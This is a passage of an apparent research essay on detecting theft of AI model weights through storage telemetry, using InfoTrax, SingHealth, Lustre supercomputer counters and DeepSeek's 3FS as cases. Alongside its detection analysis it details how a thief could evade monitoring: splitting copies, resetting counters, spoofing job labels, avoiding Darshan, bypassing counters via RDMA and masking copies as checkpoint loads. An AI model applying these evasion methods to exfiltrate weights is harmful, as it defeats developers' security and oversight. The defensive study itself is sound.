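In Parliament on 6 August 2018, before the committee had begun its hearings, Iswaran attributed the attack to state-linked actors. After hearing evidence from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, supported by international expert witnesses, the committee made the slightly narrower finding that a skilled actor with the characteristics of an advanced persistent threat group had carried it out. Advanced persistent threat groups run long campaigns to steal information or disrupt operations, and Iswaran described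 them as "typically state-linked".

He told Parliament in January 2019 that the government knew who the attacker was but would not say, for reasons of national security. Officials have publicly identified only the class of attacker, and the evidence for the attacker's identity is in a classified version of the report. The performance monitor did not help identify the attacker, because a query uses the same resources whoever runs it.

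### InfoTrax and the full server

InfoTrax runs web portals that distributors for multi-level marketing companies use to recruit other distributors and place orders. By September 2016 it held personal information on about 11.8 million consumers. The main account of the theft comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accused InfoTrax and its former chief executive, Mark Rawlins, of failing to protect this data. They settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* ended the case, so the account consists of allegations that no court has tested.

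According to the FTC, an intruder exploited weaknesses in InfoTrax's server and a client's website in 2014 and uploaded code that gave remote access. The FTC's complaint lists 17 undetected entries between 5 May 2014 and 23 February 2016. On 2 March 2016 an intruder queried several databases and gained access to the personal information of about one million consumers. On 7 March, InfoTrax received alerts that one of its servers had reached its maximum capacity, because an archive file in which the intruder had been collecting data had filled the disk. According to the complaint, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Utah Company and Its Former CEO Settle with FTC*, this was the only reason InfoTrax received any alerts.

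The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reports more than 20 intrusions in its summary, *FTC finalizes settlement with InfoTrax for failure to safeguard consumer data*. The count of 17 stops in February, so later intrusions probably account for the difference. Two of these came after the alarm. Infosecurity Magazine dates them to 14 and 29 March and says that the intruder planted software to harvest payment card details. InfoTrax had started to remove the intruder by then, so the alarm led to a response but did not end the theft.

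The FTC's account for businesses gives neither the size of the archive nor the amount of free space on the server, so it is hard to judge how lucky the discovery was. Records on a million people at 1,000 bytes each would make a file of only 1 GB. Either the archive held much more than the records from 2 March, or the server was already close to full. If the server was close to full, an ordinary week's growth might have set off the same alert, and staff might have cleared some space without asking why.

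### How a free-space alarm works

A free-space alarm compares the unused part of a disk with a limit, often a percentage of the disk's capacity. Let C be the capacity, F the free space before the thief starts, and t the fraction at which the alarm sounds. The thief can write

F − tC

bytes before anybody gets a message. A full disk has no bytes left at all, so an alarm set at zero, as InfoTrax's seems to have been, comes when programs on the server are already failing to save their data.

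Suppose a thief wants to stage a 1 TB file, roughly a full-size copy of MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The table compares two hypothetical systems, a small server and a 10-petabyte (10,000 TB) store. Both are 60 per cent full and have an alarm that goes off when free space falls to 10 per cent.

| | Small server | Large store |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2 TB | 10,000 TB |
| Free before the copy | 0.8 TB | 4,000 TB |
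| Free space at which the alarm sounds | 0.2 TB | 1,000 TB |
| Amount the thief can write first | 0.6 TB | 3,000 TB |
| Share of capacity that 1 TB takes up | 50% | 0.01% |

The thief can't fit the whole file on the small server. At one gigabit per second, the alarm sounds after 80 minutes, and the disk fills 27 minutes later with a fifth of the file still to be copied. On the large store, the thief could write the same file 3,000 times before the alarm sounded. One copy would set it off only if the store were already within 1 TB of its limit. If the store normally grows by 20 TB a day, the copy would bring the alarm forward by 72 minutes, and an engineer looking for the cause would find ordinary growth.

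Some monitoring software extrapolates from the recent write rate and warns when a disk is on track to fill within a few hours. This helps a lot on the small server, where a copy at one gigabit per second would fill 0.8 TB in an hour and 47 minutes. A rule set at four hours could trigger after two or three readings. On the large store, the same copy on its own would take 370 days to fill the 4,000 TB.

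A careful thief can avoid the alarm on a small server too. The thief can check the free space with one command and choose another machine if there is too little. Compression may also be enough, since the 235 GB version of a trillion-parameter model would leave 565 GB free on the small server, well above the limit. Or the thief can stage the file in 50 GB pieces and delete each one after sending it, so that free space never falls below 750 GB. The InfoTrax intruder took none of these precautions, or took them badly, perhaps because 17 entries over nearly two years had met no resistance.

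At an AI developer, a free-space alarm would therefore be most useful on machines where thieves might temporarily store the weights, such as laptops, login servers and small virtual machines, and almost useless on the main storage.

### What saved free-space readings can show

Free disk space is a gauge, a reading that can go down as well as up, unlike the byte totals on a network port. If a thief writes a file and deletes it between two readings, the second reading looks the same as the first, but the counter of bytes written to the disk would still have risen by the file's size.

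A staging file usually stays in place for a while, because the thief has to finish gathering the data and then send it. On the small server, a monitoring system that polls every five minutes would record free disk space falling by 37.5 GB at each reading while the file grew, then staying level, then suddenly recovering when the thief deleted the file. The total drop gives the size of the file as stored, and the rate of the drop gives the speed at which the data arrived.

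This pattern has many innocent causes. Database exports, software updates and backups all take up disk space temporarily. Disks also commonly fill up because a program repeats the same error and its log file keeps growing. Disk readings, like port counters, don't include file names that could distinguish these cases from a theft.

Routine maintenance can also destroy the better evidence. An engineer who receives a full-disk alert will often delete the largest file to restore service. In a theft, that file might be the thief's archive, the only thing that could show exactly what the thief had taken. InfoTrax evidently looked further, since the FTC says the alert led it to begin removing the intruder. If it had only cleared the disk, the readings would have shown free space falling and then recovering, with no file left to explain the change.

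The FTC alleges that one of the databases the intruder entered was an old file that InfoTrax did not know it still had. This weakens any disk evidence, because staff who don't know what belongs on a server can't easily tell which file is new. A developer that keeps a list of its checkpoints and their sizes could more easily spot a copy, at least if the thief had not compressed or converted it.

### A processor spike in 2025

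*From CPU Spikes to Defense* (2025) is the security vendor Varonis' account of its own work for an unnamed customer, and also serves as an advertisement. The customer noticed a spike in processor use on a server. Varonis says an intruder caused it by copying files to cloud storage, and links the intruder to the RansomHub ransomware gang. Varonis also recorded nearly 270,000 file reads that day by a user who averaged 1,000, and its software issued alerts about them.

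### Security tools that missed the thefts

These cases are weak evidence that operations staff catch thieves better than security staff do. A disk alarm exposed the theft at InfoTrax, but the company had hardly any security monitoring to compare it with. The FTC alleges that InfoTrax had no effective means of spotting suspicious queries, did not check whether anyone had altered its files, and did not regularly look for unauthorised transfers of sensitive data. The FTC thinks that readily available and affordable tools could have reduced the risk.

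SingHealth had more protection, and the committee heavily criticized people who saw signs of an attack and did not respond. The performance monitor was useful there because its alerts reached an analyst who did respond. Another analyst might have cancelled the slow queries without investigating. In the Varonis case, the vendor's security software issued its own alerts, so the processor spike was at most the first warning that anyone noticed.

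The cases also don't give a success rate for operations alarms, because a theft that sets off no alarm is less likely to be discovered and so less likely to lead to an inquiry or a complaint. InfoTrax slightly corrects for this bias, because its investigators found earlier entries that nobody had noticed at the time. The FTC counts 17 entries that set off no alert before the disk filled up. The intruder may not have copied much data each time, so the alarm could have detected a larger share of thefts than of entries, but the FTC's account doesn't show that it did.

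### From a live alarm to old readings

Both alarms went off while the intruder was still active. The SingHealth administrators could read the text of the running queries, and InfoTrax had the archive on its disk. An investigator with only saved performance and capacity readings would not have had that evidence, and these cases don't show that such readings would have revealed the thefts months later.

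For the SingHealth kind of theft, they probably wouldn't have. Suppose that staff at the invented hospital make two million ordinary lookups a day at four blocks each. The daily total is 8 million blocks, and one bulk query adds 183,000, or 2.3 per cent. If the total ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the signal-to-noise ratio is

183,000 / 400,000 ≈ 0.46.

The rule that checked each query separately would have flagged the bulk query immediately, because its 183,000 blocks exceeded the 100,000-block limit. Once the monitoring software has added that query to the day's total, nobody can pick it out. To find it later, the hospital would have to keep the block count of each query, and preferably its text and the account that ran it. Such a record would be similar to a security log and just as vulnerable to deletion.

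Disk readings would be better evidence of a theft like the one at InfoTrax if the archive stayed on the server long enough. Suppose a thief leaves a 0.5 TB file on the small server for three full days. Average free space on each day falls by 0.5 TB, a quarter of the server's capacity, so the drop would be clear even in a database that keeps only daily averages. If the thief deletes the file after two hours, that day's average falls by only 0.5 × 2/24 ≈ 0.04 TB, or 2 per cent of capacity, which a backup or a large software update could easily cause.

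## Read counters on the Lustre file systems of supercomputer centres

The daily total in the hospital example hid a bulk query because it combined everyone's reads. Supercomputer centres have the same problem on a larger scale, since thousands of jobs (programs that a scheduler starts for users) read from one shared file system. To find out which job is responsible when the file system slows down, several centres keep separate byte counts for each machine or job, and a few have published their data. These figures show how much data jobs ordinarily read from a large file system and how much that varies, so they make a signal-to-noise calculation more realistic than invented numbers would.

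### How Lustre serves a file

Lustre is a parallel file system that many of these centres use. A metadata server keeps the names of files, their permissions and the locations of their contents. Object storage servers keep the contents themselves, on groups of disks called object storage targets (OSTs). Any computer that uses the file system is a client. When a program on a client reads a file, three things happen:

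1. The client asks the metadata server to open the file by name.
2. The metadata server checks the user's permission and replies with a list of the storage targets that hold the file.
3. The client requests the contents directly from the storage servers, often from several at once, and puts the pieces in order.

Lustre can split a file into pieces called stripes and spread them across several storage targets. If each stripe is 1 MB and the file covers four targets, the first target holds the first, fifth and ninth megabytes, the second holds the second, sixth and tenth, and so on. *Tools for Analyzing Parallel I/O* (Kunkel, Betke and colleagues, 2018) recommends one target per file when a program has many files that few tasks read at the same time, and more targets for huge files or files that many tasks share. A checkpoint of a large AI model is huge and shared, so its stripes would probably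 cover many targets.

This design also explains why Lustre's byte counts don't include file names. The storage servers send and count a file's contents without ever handling its name, which goes through the metadata server, and that server handles none of the contents.

### Where Lustre counts the bytes

| Counter | Kept on | What it totals |
|---|---|---|
| Storage target | Storage server | All bytes that clients read from one target |
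| Client connection | Storage server | Bytes that one client read from one target |
| Job, where enabled | Storage server | Bytes that clients read from one target under one job's label |
| Application reads | Client | Bytes that programs on that machine read |

Nolin's *Lustre Monitoring and Statistics Guide* gives a sample from a storage target that had handled 27,846,475 reads, totalling 14.4 TB. The reads ranged from 4,096 to 1,048,576 bytes and averaged about 518 kB. With two such samples, an investigator can calculate the number of bytes read between them and the average read size. A program that copies a large file from beginning to end would mostly make reads of the maximum size, so copying 1 TB would take a little under a million reads.

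An administrator can reset some of these counters to zero. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre IO Monitoring* gives the command for the client's counters and suggests running it before measuring a program. An intruder with root rights on the client could do the same after a copy, but would need root rights on the storage servers to change the totals there. A reset also appears as a sudden fall in any saved readings, but someone has to treat that fall as suspicious, and performance analysts have good reason to discard such readings, as happened on the Blue Waters supercomputer.

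### What Blue Waters kept

Blue Waters, at the University of Illinois, had 26,864 compute nodes (the individual computers in a supercomputer) and three Lustre file systems. The largest, for temporary data, held about 22 PB. Jones, White and colleagues (2017), in *Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)*, studied about 4.6 million jobs that ran between April 2013 and September 2016. They had three sources for file traffic:

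- Monitoring software on the Lustre servers recorded how much each file system read and wrote. The report shows these figures as 30-day averages.
- A program called LDMS collected readings from every compute node once a minute, including the bytes that the node had read from and written to Lustre.
- Darshan, a logging library that programs load when they run, recorded each program's file activity.

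The raw monitoring data, which also covered memory and processors, came to about 95 TB. Jones and colleagues needed 35,000 node-hours on Blue Waters itself to process it, which created another 250 TB in 100 million files. They then reduced this to one or two records per job.

The data had large gaps. LDMS began only in March 2014 and covered 71 per cent of the jobs, while Darshan covered 14 per cent. Until 15 January 2016, a fault made the collector undercount the bytes that nodes exchanged with Lustre, so less than nine months of the study's three and a half years have valid client figures. Jones and colleagues also found that in about 40 per cent of jobs, one tool recorded writes and the other recorded none. Both recorded writes and agreed on the amount to within 20 per cent in only 14 per cent of jobs. They suggest that the tools track different kinds of file access. An investigator with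 only one of the tools could easily have concluded that a job had moved no data.

Some counters gave physically impossible values for a while and then recovered, which made the calculated traffic negative. This affected the Lustre figures for jobs that made up 0.1 per cent of all node-hours, and Jones and colleagues ignored the counters for those jobs. That is reasonable in a study of workloads, but in a theft investigation it would mean discarding readings that an intruder had spoiled by resetting a counter.

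### A 1 TB read on Blue Waters

Traffic on the largest file system peaked at close to 10 PB a month. One copy of a 1 TB checkpoint would have added

1 TB / 10,000 TB = 0.01 per cent.

Jones and colleagues give no standard deviation, but they describe a fair amount of fluctuation even in the monthly figures, so nobody could have detected the copy in them. Hourly readings would have helped only a little. At the peak rate, the file system moved an average of 13.9 TB an hour. If the standard deviation of the hourly totals was about equal to that average, which is a mild assumption for this kind of traffic, a 1 TB copy that took less than an hour would have had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/13.9, or 0.07.

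Readings for each storage target could have been better evidence, depending on how many targets the file was striped across. The file system had 360 targets by the time of the report, so each moved about 39 GB an hour at the peak. Reading a file striped across all 360 would have added 2.8 GB to each target's traffic, or about four minutes' worth at that rate. If the file had been on only four targets, each would have sent an extra 250 GB, or about six and a half hours' worth.

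The copy would have been much easier to notice in the counters of a single node. If a thief's job had read the file at 1 GB per second, it would have taken 1,000 seconds, and LDMS would have recorded about 17 consecutive readings of some 60 GB each. In the Darshan data, 90 per cent of jobs spent less than 0.04 per cent of their running time reading and writing files. For a 24-hour job, that is less than 35 seconds, and the copy would have taken nearly 30 times as long.

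An ordinary data analysis program can also read a terabyte, so the investigator would want to know where the data went next. Most nodes had 64 GB of memory, so the job could not have kept the file in memory. It must have discarded the data, written them somewhere else or sent them over the network. Jones and colleagues used only the bytes that nodes received from the network, because of problems with the data on bytes sent. The received-byte figures also mixed file traffic with the messages that nodes exchange during a calculation.

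A very fast copy might be missing from the summary, because Jones and colleagues excluded single-node jobs of three minutes or less, which produced too few readings to analyse. Each pair of nodes could exchange at most 9.6 GB per second with the network, and at that rate a thief could have read 1 TB in 104 seconds. Lustre clients of the time were probably much slower than this, but the exclusion would matter more on today's faster networks.

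### The ordinary variation on ARCHER

*LASSi* (Sivalingam, Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that helped support staff at ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, find out why users' jobs ran slowly. The tool used readings from the Lustre servers, totalled over three-minute periods and saved in a database on a separate management server. ARCHER's version of Lustre was too old to count bytes by job, so the tool took each node's traffic and looked up in the scheduler's records which application had been running there. This worked because jobs did not usually share nodes. A three-minute reading could cover the end of one job and the start of the next, but Sivalingam and colleagues considered the resulting errors negligible for jobs that ran for hours.

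LASSi added the readings up by hour, and the published analysis covers 15 months. For each file system it gives the average amount that one application read in an hour, and the standard deviation as a multiple of that average. This is enough to work out how far a 1 TB read within one hour would have stood out from other applications:

| File system | Average read per application per hour | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio of 1 TB |
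|---|---|---|---|
| fs2 | 5.4 GB | 71 GB | 14 |
| fs3 | 4.5 GB | 116 GB | 8.6 |
| fs4 | 13.9 GB | 70 GB | 14 |

These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because a standard deviation 13 times the average (as on fs2) means that a small number of applications read enormous amounts while the rest read very little. The normal distribution therefore doesn't apply. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the values can lie k or more standard deviations above the average. For a read of 1 TB, k is 14.1 and the limit is one in 200. The fs2 figures cover about 1.13 million application-hours, so as many as 5,600 of them, or 12 a day, could have involved legitimate reads of 1 TB or more. The true number may have been far lower, since the published averages only set the upper limit.

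The same figures give a rough ratio for the file system as a whole. About 100 applications used fs2 at any one time, and together they read about 0.56 TB an hour. If their reads varied independently, the standard deviation of the hourly total was about √100 × 71 GB, or 0.7 TB, and the ratio for a 1 TB copy was

1 TB / 0.7 TB ≈ 1.4.

Separating the traffic by application therefore improved the ratio about tenfold. Sivalingam and colleagues found that users sometimes ran many similar tasks at once, so the reads were not fully independent and the ratio for the whole file system was probably below 1.4.

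LASSi did not report these ratios to the support staff. It calculated a "risk" for each type of operation x:

risk = (x − 2 × average) / (2 × average).

For a 1 TB read in one hour on fs2, the risk from the number of bytes is about 91. The number of read requests adds about 16 if the thief's program reads 1 MB at a time. The job would probably have appeared on the daily chart of applications that were straining the storage servers, but staff might not have worried about it. In one example, four jobs ran at normal speed while the risks to the storage servers added up to 502 over their running time. Sivalingam and colleagues also advised staff to check, when the storage risk was high, whether the application was reading in wastefully small pieces. Lustre works best with reads of at least 1 MB, so a program that copied weights from beginning to end would have passed this check.

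### What a job's label adds

Newer versions of Lustre can count bytes by job without using the scheduler's records. Google Cloud's *Lustre commands*, a 2026 reference page for its managed Lustre service, says this feature is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, the client attaches a label to each request, and the storage servers keep a separate total for each label. The label may be the scheduler's job number, or the program's name and the user ID.

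The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome research centre in England, has used the feature to find its heaviest users. Beal and Holland (2022) explain in *Who Ate My IOPS?* how they packed the computing cluster, user, group and project into a label of at most 32 characters. A small program on each Lustre server publishes the totals, and a collector saves them in a time-series database. Jobs with one label, which identifies a user by number on the Tree of Life cluster and the project team135, had read 51.8 TB from a single storage target. Another graph shows one project reading 52 GB per second.

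A read count that can be traced to an account is much more useful to an investigation than the total for a port or a disk, because the developer can check the account against shifts, projects and logins. The count doesn't identify the person using the account, which a thief may have stolen.

The choice of label also affects which copies can be noticed. Sanger's label contains no job number, so the servers add together everything a user does for one project. If a thief split 1 TB into 20 jobs of 50 GB each, the copy would be hard to notice on ARCHER's fs2, where each job would exceed the average by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Sanger's method would combine the 20 jobs into one total. But if the thief used an account that already read a great deal, the combined total would hide the copy. One project label at Sanger had accumulated 1.76 PB of reads on a single storage target, and 1 TB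 is less than 0.06 per cent of that. Saving both the job number and the user would allow totals to be calculated per job and per user, but would create many more series to store. Nolin warns that per-job totals fit badly into databases that reserve fixed space for each series, because new jobs keep creating new series.

Labels can also be wrong or missing. Beal and Holland list several faults:

- Two operations sometimes wrote to the same place in memory and produced a garbled label.
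- On one storage target, 281 of 330 labels belonged to background processes of the operating system and did not identify a user's job.
- Some software that runs chains of programs hid the variable that held the label.
- Sanger's collector appeared to drop the traffic of virtual machines that used a restricted form of access to Lustre.

The last of these could hide a theft completely from the graphs, although the bytes would still count towards the totals for the storage targets. The hidden variable points to a more general weakness, which is that Lustre's servers rely on clients to identify who is reading. The servers add up reads under whatever label the client sends, as Kunkel and colleagues explain, so an intruder with root rights on a client could presumably send another user's label. The servers' count for each client connection is a useful check because it depends on the machine's network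 address, not on the label.

A job number has to be looked up in the scheduler's records, which can also contain errors. On Blue Waters, some records of program launches carried dates up to 30 days before the job ran or 70 days after it. Others seemed to come from an unrelated job with the wrong number. The LDMS collector reads the job number from a file that the scheduler updates and reports 0 if the file is missing, according to the manual page LDMS *jobid* (2016). A thief who copies files from a login node, where users prepare their work, may have no job number at all. At the German Climate Computing Center, according to Kunkel and colleagues, the monitoring system covered 24 login nodes as well as 3,340 other client nodes, so a copy from a login node would at least have raised that node's total.

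### File names from Darshan

Darshan can supply the file names that Lustre's byte counts lack. Kunkel and colleagues describe how it intercepts a program's calls to open, read and write files, keeps a compact summary for each file, and saves the summaries when the program ends. A Darshan log could therefore show that a particular program opened a particular checkpoint and read all of it.

Darshan runs inside the program it observes, so a thief can avoid it. On Blue Waters, users could leave the library out when they built a program or turn it off when they ran one. Darshan covered only 0.02 per cent of the node-hours used by NAMD, the most heavily used application on the machine. A standard copying tool that loads no Darshan library leaves no Darshan log. Because Darshan writes its log only when the program finishes, a thief could probably also avoid leaving one by killing the program after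 it copies the last byte. The summary by Jones and colleagues kept only totals for each job, such as the bytes read and the number of files opened, so file names would have to come from the original logs, even for an honest user.

### Reads that a client's cache answers

Linux keeps recently read data in a cache in spare memory. If a program reads the same data again, the client can supply it from the cache without contacting the storage servers. The client's counter of application reads still rises, but the servers' counters do not change.

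On Blue Waters, caching in a node's memory could have hidden only a small part of a 1 TB file, since a node with 64 GB could have held at most about 6 per cent of it. Some of today's AI servers have 2 TB of memory, enough to hold the whole file. A thief who takes over such a server soon after it has loaded the weights might copy them from memory without adding to the storage servers' read totals.

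Some programs map a file into memory, and the operating system fetches each part when the program needs it. This involves no ordinary read calls, so the client's counter of application reads should miss it, while the storage servers still count the requests. If the collector saved both counters, comparing them could help show how a program read the file.

Caches on the storage servers matter less. Nolin describes the servers' byte totals as sums over the read requests a target has handled, so the totals include requests that a server answers from its own memory, which only the disk counters omit.

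### Traffic that bypasses the operating system

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network adapter copy data from one machine's memory straight into another's. The operating system sets up the transfer but does not process each packet. Linux's ordinary network counters total the packets that pass through the operating system, so they can miss a terabyte that arrives by RDMA. The adapter and the switch still handle every packet, and each keeps its own counts.

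Copying files from Lustre may not show up on a machine's ordinary network graph, even if the thief uses a plain copy command. Lustre's manual describes connections over ordinary TCP/IP networks and over InfiniBand, a fast network that many supercomputers use. On InfiniBand, Lustre itself moves file contents by RDMA, so the thief needs no special skill. An investigator who found a flat line on the graph would need to check whether the storage traffic used that interface. The manual also gives a command that prints traffic statistics from Lustre's own networking software, but a developer would have to collect them regularly for them to be useful months later.

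### What centres run now

Blue Waters and ARCHER have shut down, and their monitoring methods are dated. Lustre now has a built-in option to count bytes by job, so centres no longer need to combine node traffic with scheduler records as LASSi did. The development version of ClusterCockpit, a current monitoring package, includes a collector for these counts. According to its documentation, only root can read them, so an intruder with an ordinary account can't easily check what the servers have recorded.

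Some recent systems provide more than byte counts. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes software called Icicle that continuously streams events from a Lustre file system for storage and search, which makes its output more like a security log than a counter.

Centres keep the readings for varying periods, which may be quite short. In 2018 the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which uses a different parallel file system, gave its users charts of their jobs from the previous two weeks. By default, Lustre servers discard a job's totals after about ten minutes without activity, so a collector that polls once an hour would miss many short jobs.

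### Performance tools as a search for theft

Jones and colleagues studied how scientists used Blue Waters, Sivalingam and colleagues tried to explain slow jobs, and Beal and Holland tried to find heavy users. Their publications give no detection rate or false alarm rate for theft, and their success at other tasks does not establish either rate.

LASSi has the most impressive record of these. According to Sivalingam and colleagues, over more than six months it identified the applications responsible for every slowdown that users reported. Each search began with a complaint that gave staff a job and a date to start from. A thief reading at 1 GB per second would probably not slow other users enough to prompt a complaint.

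The easiest tool to adapt may be a short script that both Nolin and Kunkel et al. mention. It lists every job whose activity exceeds a limit, such as five million file openings. A developer could set the limit at 1 TB of reads. Compressing the weights would not help a thief stay under it, because the thief has to read the original files first. On ARCHER's fs2, the list would have had at most about 12 entries a day, few enough for someone to check each one against the user's assigned work.

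## Storage counters at an AI developer, where loading weights is routine

On ARCHER's fs2, a list of every job that read 1 TB in an hour would have had at most about a dozen entries a day. An AI developer's list would be much longer. Servers have to read a model's weights before running it, and training jobs read them again whenever they restart, so a thief's copy would be one more read of the same files.

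The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has published the code and a description of its storage system, the Fire-Flyer File System (3FS). DeepSeek publicly releases the weights of its main models, so it has less to fear from weight theft than a company that keeps its weights secret. Its storage system still shows the scale and speed at which an AI developer reads files.

### How 3FS delivers a file

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster with 10,000 GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) in about 1,250 servers. Another 180 storage servers hold 16 solid-state drives each, 2,880 in all. Lockwood, who writes notes on storage systems, puts the raw capacity at 44 PB. 3FS keeps two copies of everything, which leaves about 22 PB for files, roughly as much as the largest file system on Blue Waters.

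3FS cuts each file into chunks and spreads them over many drives. A read then takes four steps:

1. The client looks up the file's size and location through a metadata service.
2. It sends requests to the storage servers that hold the chunks. Either copy of a chunk will do.
3. The storage server reads the chunk from its drive and asks the client for permission to send it, so that too many servers don't send at once.
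4. The server writes the chunk straight into the client's memory by RDMA.

In this design every request reaches a drive, so the bytes that a storage server's drives deliver should roughly match the bytes that its network adapters send to clients. A large gap between the two would be a reason to suspect a fault or an altered reading. When writing, however, 3FS has to update both copies, so a thief who staged a 1 TB file on 3FS itself would add 2 TB to the drives' write totals.

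### A 1 TB read at DeepSeek's speeds

In its introduction to the code, DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System*, the company gives the result of a read test on a cluster of this size. More than 500 clients together read about 6.6 TiB per second, or 7.3 TB per second, while training jobs continued in the background. At that combined rate,

1 TB / 7.3 TB per second ≈ 0.14 seconds.

A thief using one client could not copy that fast. Each client in the test had one 200-gigabit network adapter, which carries at most 25 GB per second, so copying 1 TB would take at least 40 seconds. That is still much shorter than a five-minute polling interval, so the whole copy would usually fall within one reading.

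Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that the training jobs in the background read another 1.4 TB per second during the test. This gives a rough baseline, although it comes from a single occasion. At that rate, training alone reads 420 TB in five minutes, and a 1 TB copy adds 0.24 per cent. Even if ordinary reads varied by only 10 per cent from one interval to the next, the signal-to-noise ratio for the file system as a whole would be

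1 TB / 42 TB ≈ 0.02.

Separating the reads by client makes a copy much easier to detect. If about 750 servers were running the training jobs and shared the reads evenly, each would read about 560 GB in five minutes. A copy through one of them would nearly triple that server's reading. If the standard deviation were as large as the average, the increase would be about 1.8 standard deviations, which is suggestive, but a threshold that low would produce many false alarms across 750 servers.

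Training data are only one source of this traffic. In another of DeepSeek's tests, a program sorted 110.5 TiB of data in half an hour. It worked in two phases, and both read from 3FS and wrote to it. If each phase read the full dataset once, the job read about 243 TB, equal to more than 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Developers run similar large jobs when they prepare training data.

### The readings that 3FS saves

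3FS includes a monitoring program, monitor_collector, which receives measurements from the other parts of 3FS and saves them in ClickHouse, a database suited to large volumes of such records. A downloadable Grafana dashboard, *3FS Fuse*, uses that database to graph the activity of clients that use 3FS as an ordinary folder.

The most useful storage counter for a theft investigator would be one that counts each client separately. CSDN's *3FS集群化部署*, a user's log of installing 3FS on four machines in March 2025, reproduces a configuration file with a setting called record_bytes_per_peer. As the name suggests, it makes the software count bytes separately for each machine at the other end of an RDMA connection. The setting is off in this file, but the file is for the monitoring program, which handles little RDMA traffic. The setting would matter on the storage servers.

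The extra load from turning it on there looks modest. With 180 storage servers and 1,250 clients, there are 225,000 pairs of machines, and one reading a minute for each pair comes to 324 million readings a day. At 16 bytes each, that is about 5 GB a day before labels and indexes, which is tiny next to 22 PB of storage. The database would still have to handle 225,000 separate series, and an engineer who only wants to know whether the file system is healthy has little use for them.

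The saved readings may also be too easy to delete. The CSDN user put ClickHouse on the machine that runs the metadata service, and so does Kunpeng's *Deploying monitor_collector*, an installation guide from Huawei's server processor business. In both setups, the monitoring program's configuration file contains the database password in plain text. An intruder who gained root access to that machine could delete the traffic history and tamper with the records of file names. DeepSeek may well arrange its clusters differently.

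### The total inside each drive

Every drive of the type that 3FS uses, called NVMe, also keeps a lifetime total named Data Units Read. Intel defines one unit as 1,000 blocks of 512 bytes, with the count rounded up and metadata left out. So

1 TB / 512,000 bytes ≈ 1.95 million units.

A sample readout in the source code of Chromium, the open-source browser project, lists 91,339,349 units read, or nearly 46.8 TB. If that drive had held a complete 1 TB model, copying it once would have added about 2 per cent to that total.

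On 3FS the same copy adds far less to each drive. Spread evenly over 2,880 drives, it comes to 347 MB, or about 680 units, per drive. During DeepSeek's test, background training alone would have made an average drive read that much in less than a second. A single large file may be stored on fewer drives. The CSDN user told 3FS to spread each file over 16 groups of drives, which means at most 32 drives with two copies of each chunk. Each drive would then read about 31 GB, or 61,000 units, roughly a minute of background reading. A real set of weights usually consists of many files on different groups, so the amount each drive reads would probably lie between these two figures.

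Unlike a port counter, the drive's total survives a restart of the server, and an intruder can't reset it with the ordinary commands for reading a drive's health. But the total has no dates, so it can show when data moved only if somebody saved earlier values. Administrators who use the total mainly to judge when a drive will wear out may save it once a day or less often.

The total also includes reads that no client requested. When a drive fails, the system rebuilds its contents from the surviving copies. Rebuilding a full 15.36 TB drive would mean reading as many bytes from other drives as there are in 15 copies of the model. In an investigation, a list of failed drives and their replacement dates would be nearly as important as the readings.

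### Why training jobs read checkpoints

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes three types of traffic that 3FS handles: long sequential reads to load model parameters, random reads to fetch training examples, and checkpoint writes while training continues. A thief's copying of the weights would most resemble parameter loading.

An and colleagues report that a job on DeepSeek's cluster typically saves a checkpoint every five minutes, so it loses at most five minutes of progress if hardware fails. After a failure, the job reads the latest checkpoint back, which takes a few seconds because many servers each load a part. DeepSeek's scheduler also interrupts jobs when other work needs the machines, and each interrupted job saves a checkpoint and loads it again later.

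Routine checkpoint reads are hard to predict, but each should come just before a job starts or resumes. A full checkpoint read with no such event nearby is suspicious, even if the amount of data is ordinary. Checking this requires the scheduler's records, which may be incomplete if the thief had access to the scheduler.

A thief may also read less data than a job resuming training. A training checkpoint includes the optimizer's state, extra numbers that training software uses to decide how to adjust each parameter next. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need them. DeepSeek's software records the position of every block of parameters within the checkpoint, so a thief could read the parameters alone. With a common optimizer that keeps two extra numbers per parameter at the same precision, that would be a third of the checkpoint. An alarm triggered only by reads of the full size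 would miss it.

Routine maintenance can also make copying harder to detect. DeepSeek's platform tests its servers every week, and one of the tests measures storage speed under heavy load. An and colleagues don't say how long that test runs. If it ran at full speed for 40 seconds, it would read 1 TB on one server, as a fast copy would. If the tests were spread evenly over the week, 1,250 servers would produce about 180 a day. An investigator could still separate tests from copies if the tests always ran at set times or read from a dedicated volume.

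The speed of a copy may sometimes show that it is not a routine load. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes software for saving and loading checkpoints on another file system, HDFS, reports that reading one file used to run at 400 MB per second and now runs at 2 to 3 GB per second. It reports less than 100 MB per second for an ordinary HDFS client. A 1 TB file takes under seven minutes to read at 2.5 GB per second, but nearly three hours at 100 MB per second. A thief using standard tools on such a system would leave a long, low rise on a graph where legitimate loads appear as short spikes, unless the thief copied many files at once.

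A thief who controls a training job may not need to read anything from storage, because the job already has the weights in memory and can save an extra checkpoint to a folder of the thief's choice. A job that saves every five minutes writes 288 checkpoints a day, so the extra one adds only about 0.35 per cent to that day's checkpoint writes. Free space is also weak evidence, because old checkpoints must be deleted all the time. At 1.05 TB per save, the job would otherwise fill 22 PB in about 73 days.

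### 500 servers loading one model

Once training ends, servers load the finished model to answer customers' requests. Suppose that 500 servers each load a model of 1.05 TB once a day from shared storage. (This is about the size of MiMo-V2.5-Pro.) Ordinary reads come to

500 × 1.05 TB = 525 TB a day,

and one more copy adds 0.2 per cent.

That percentage sounds hopeless, but what hides the copy is the variation in the daily total, which here comes from uncertainty about how many loads there should have been. If the servers restart independently of one another and at random, the number of loads follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For N loads a day, the signal-to-noise ratio of one extra load is

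1 / √N.

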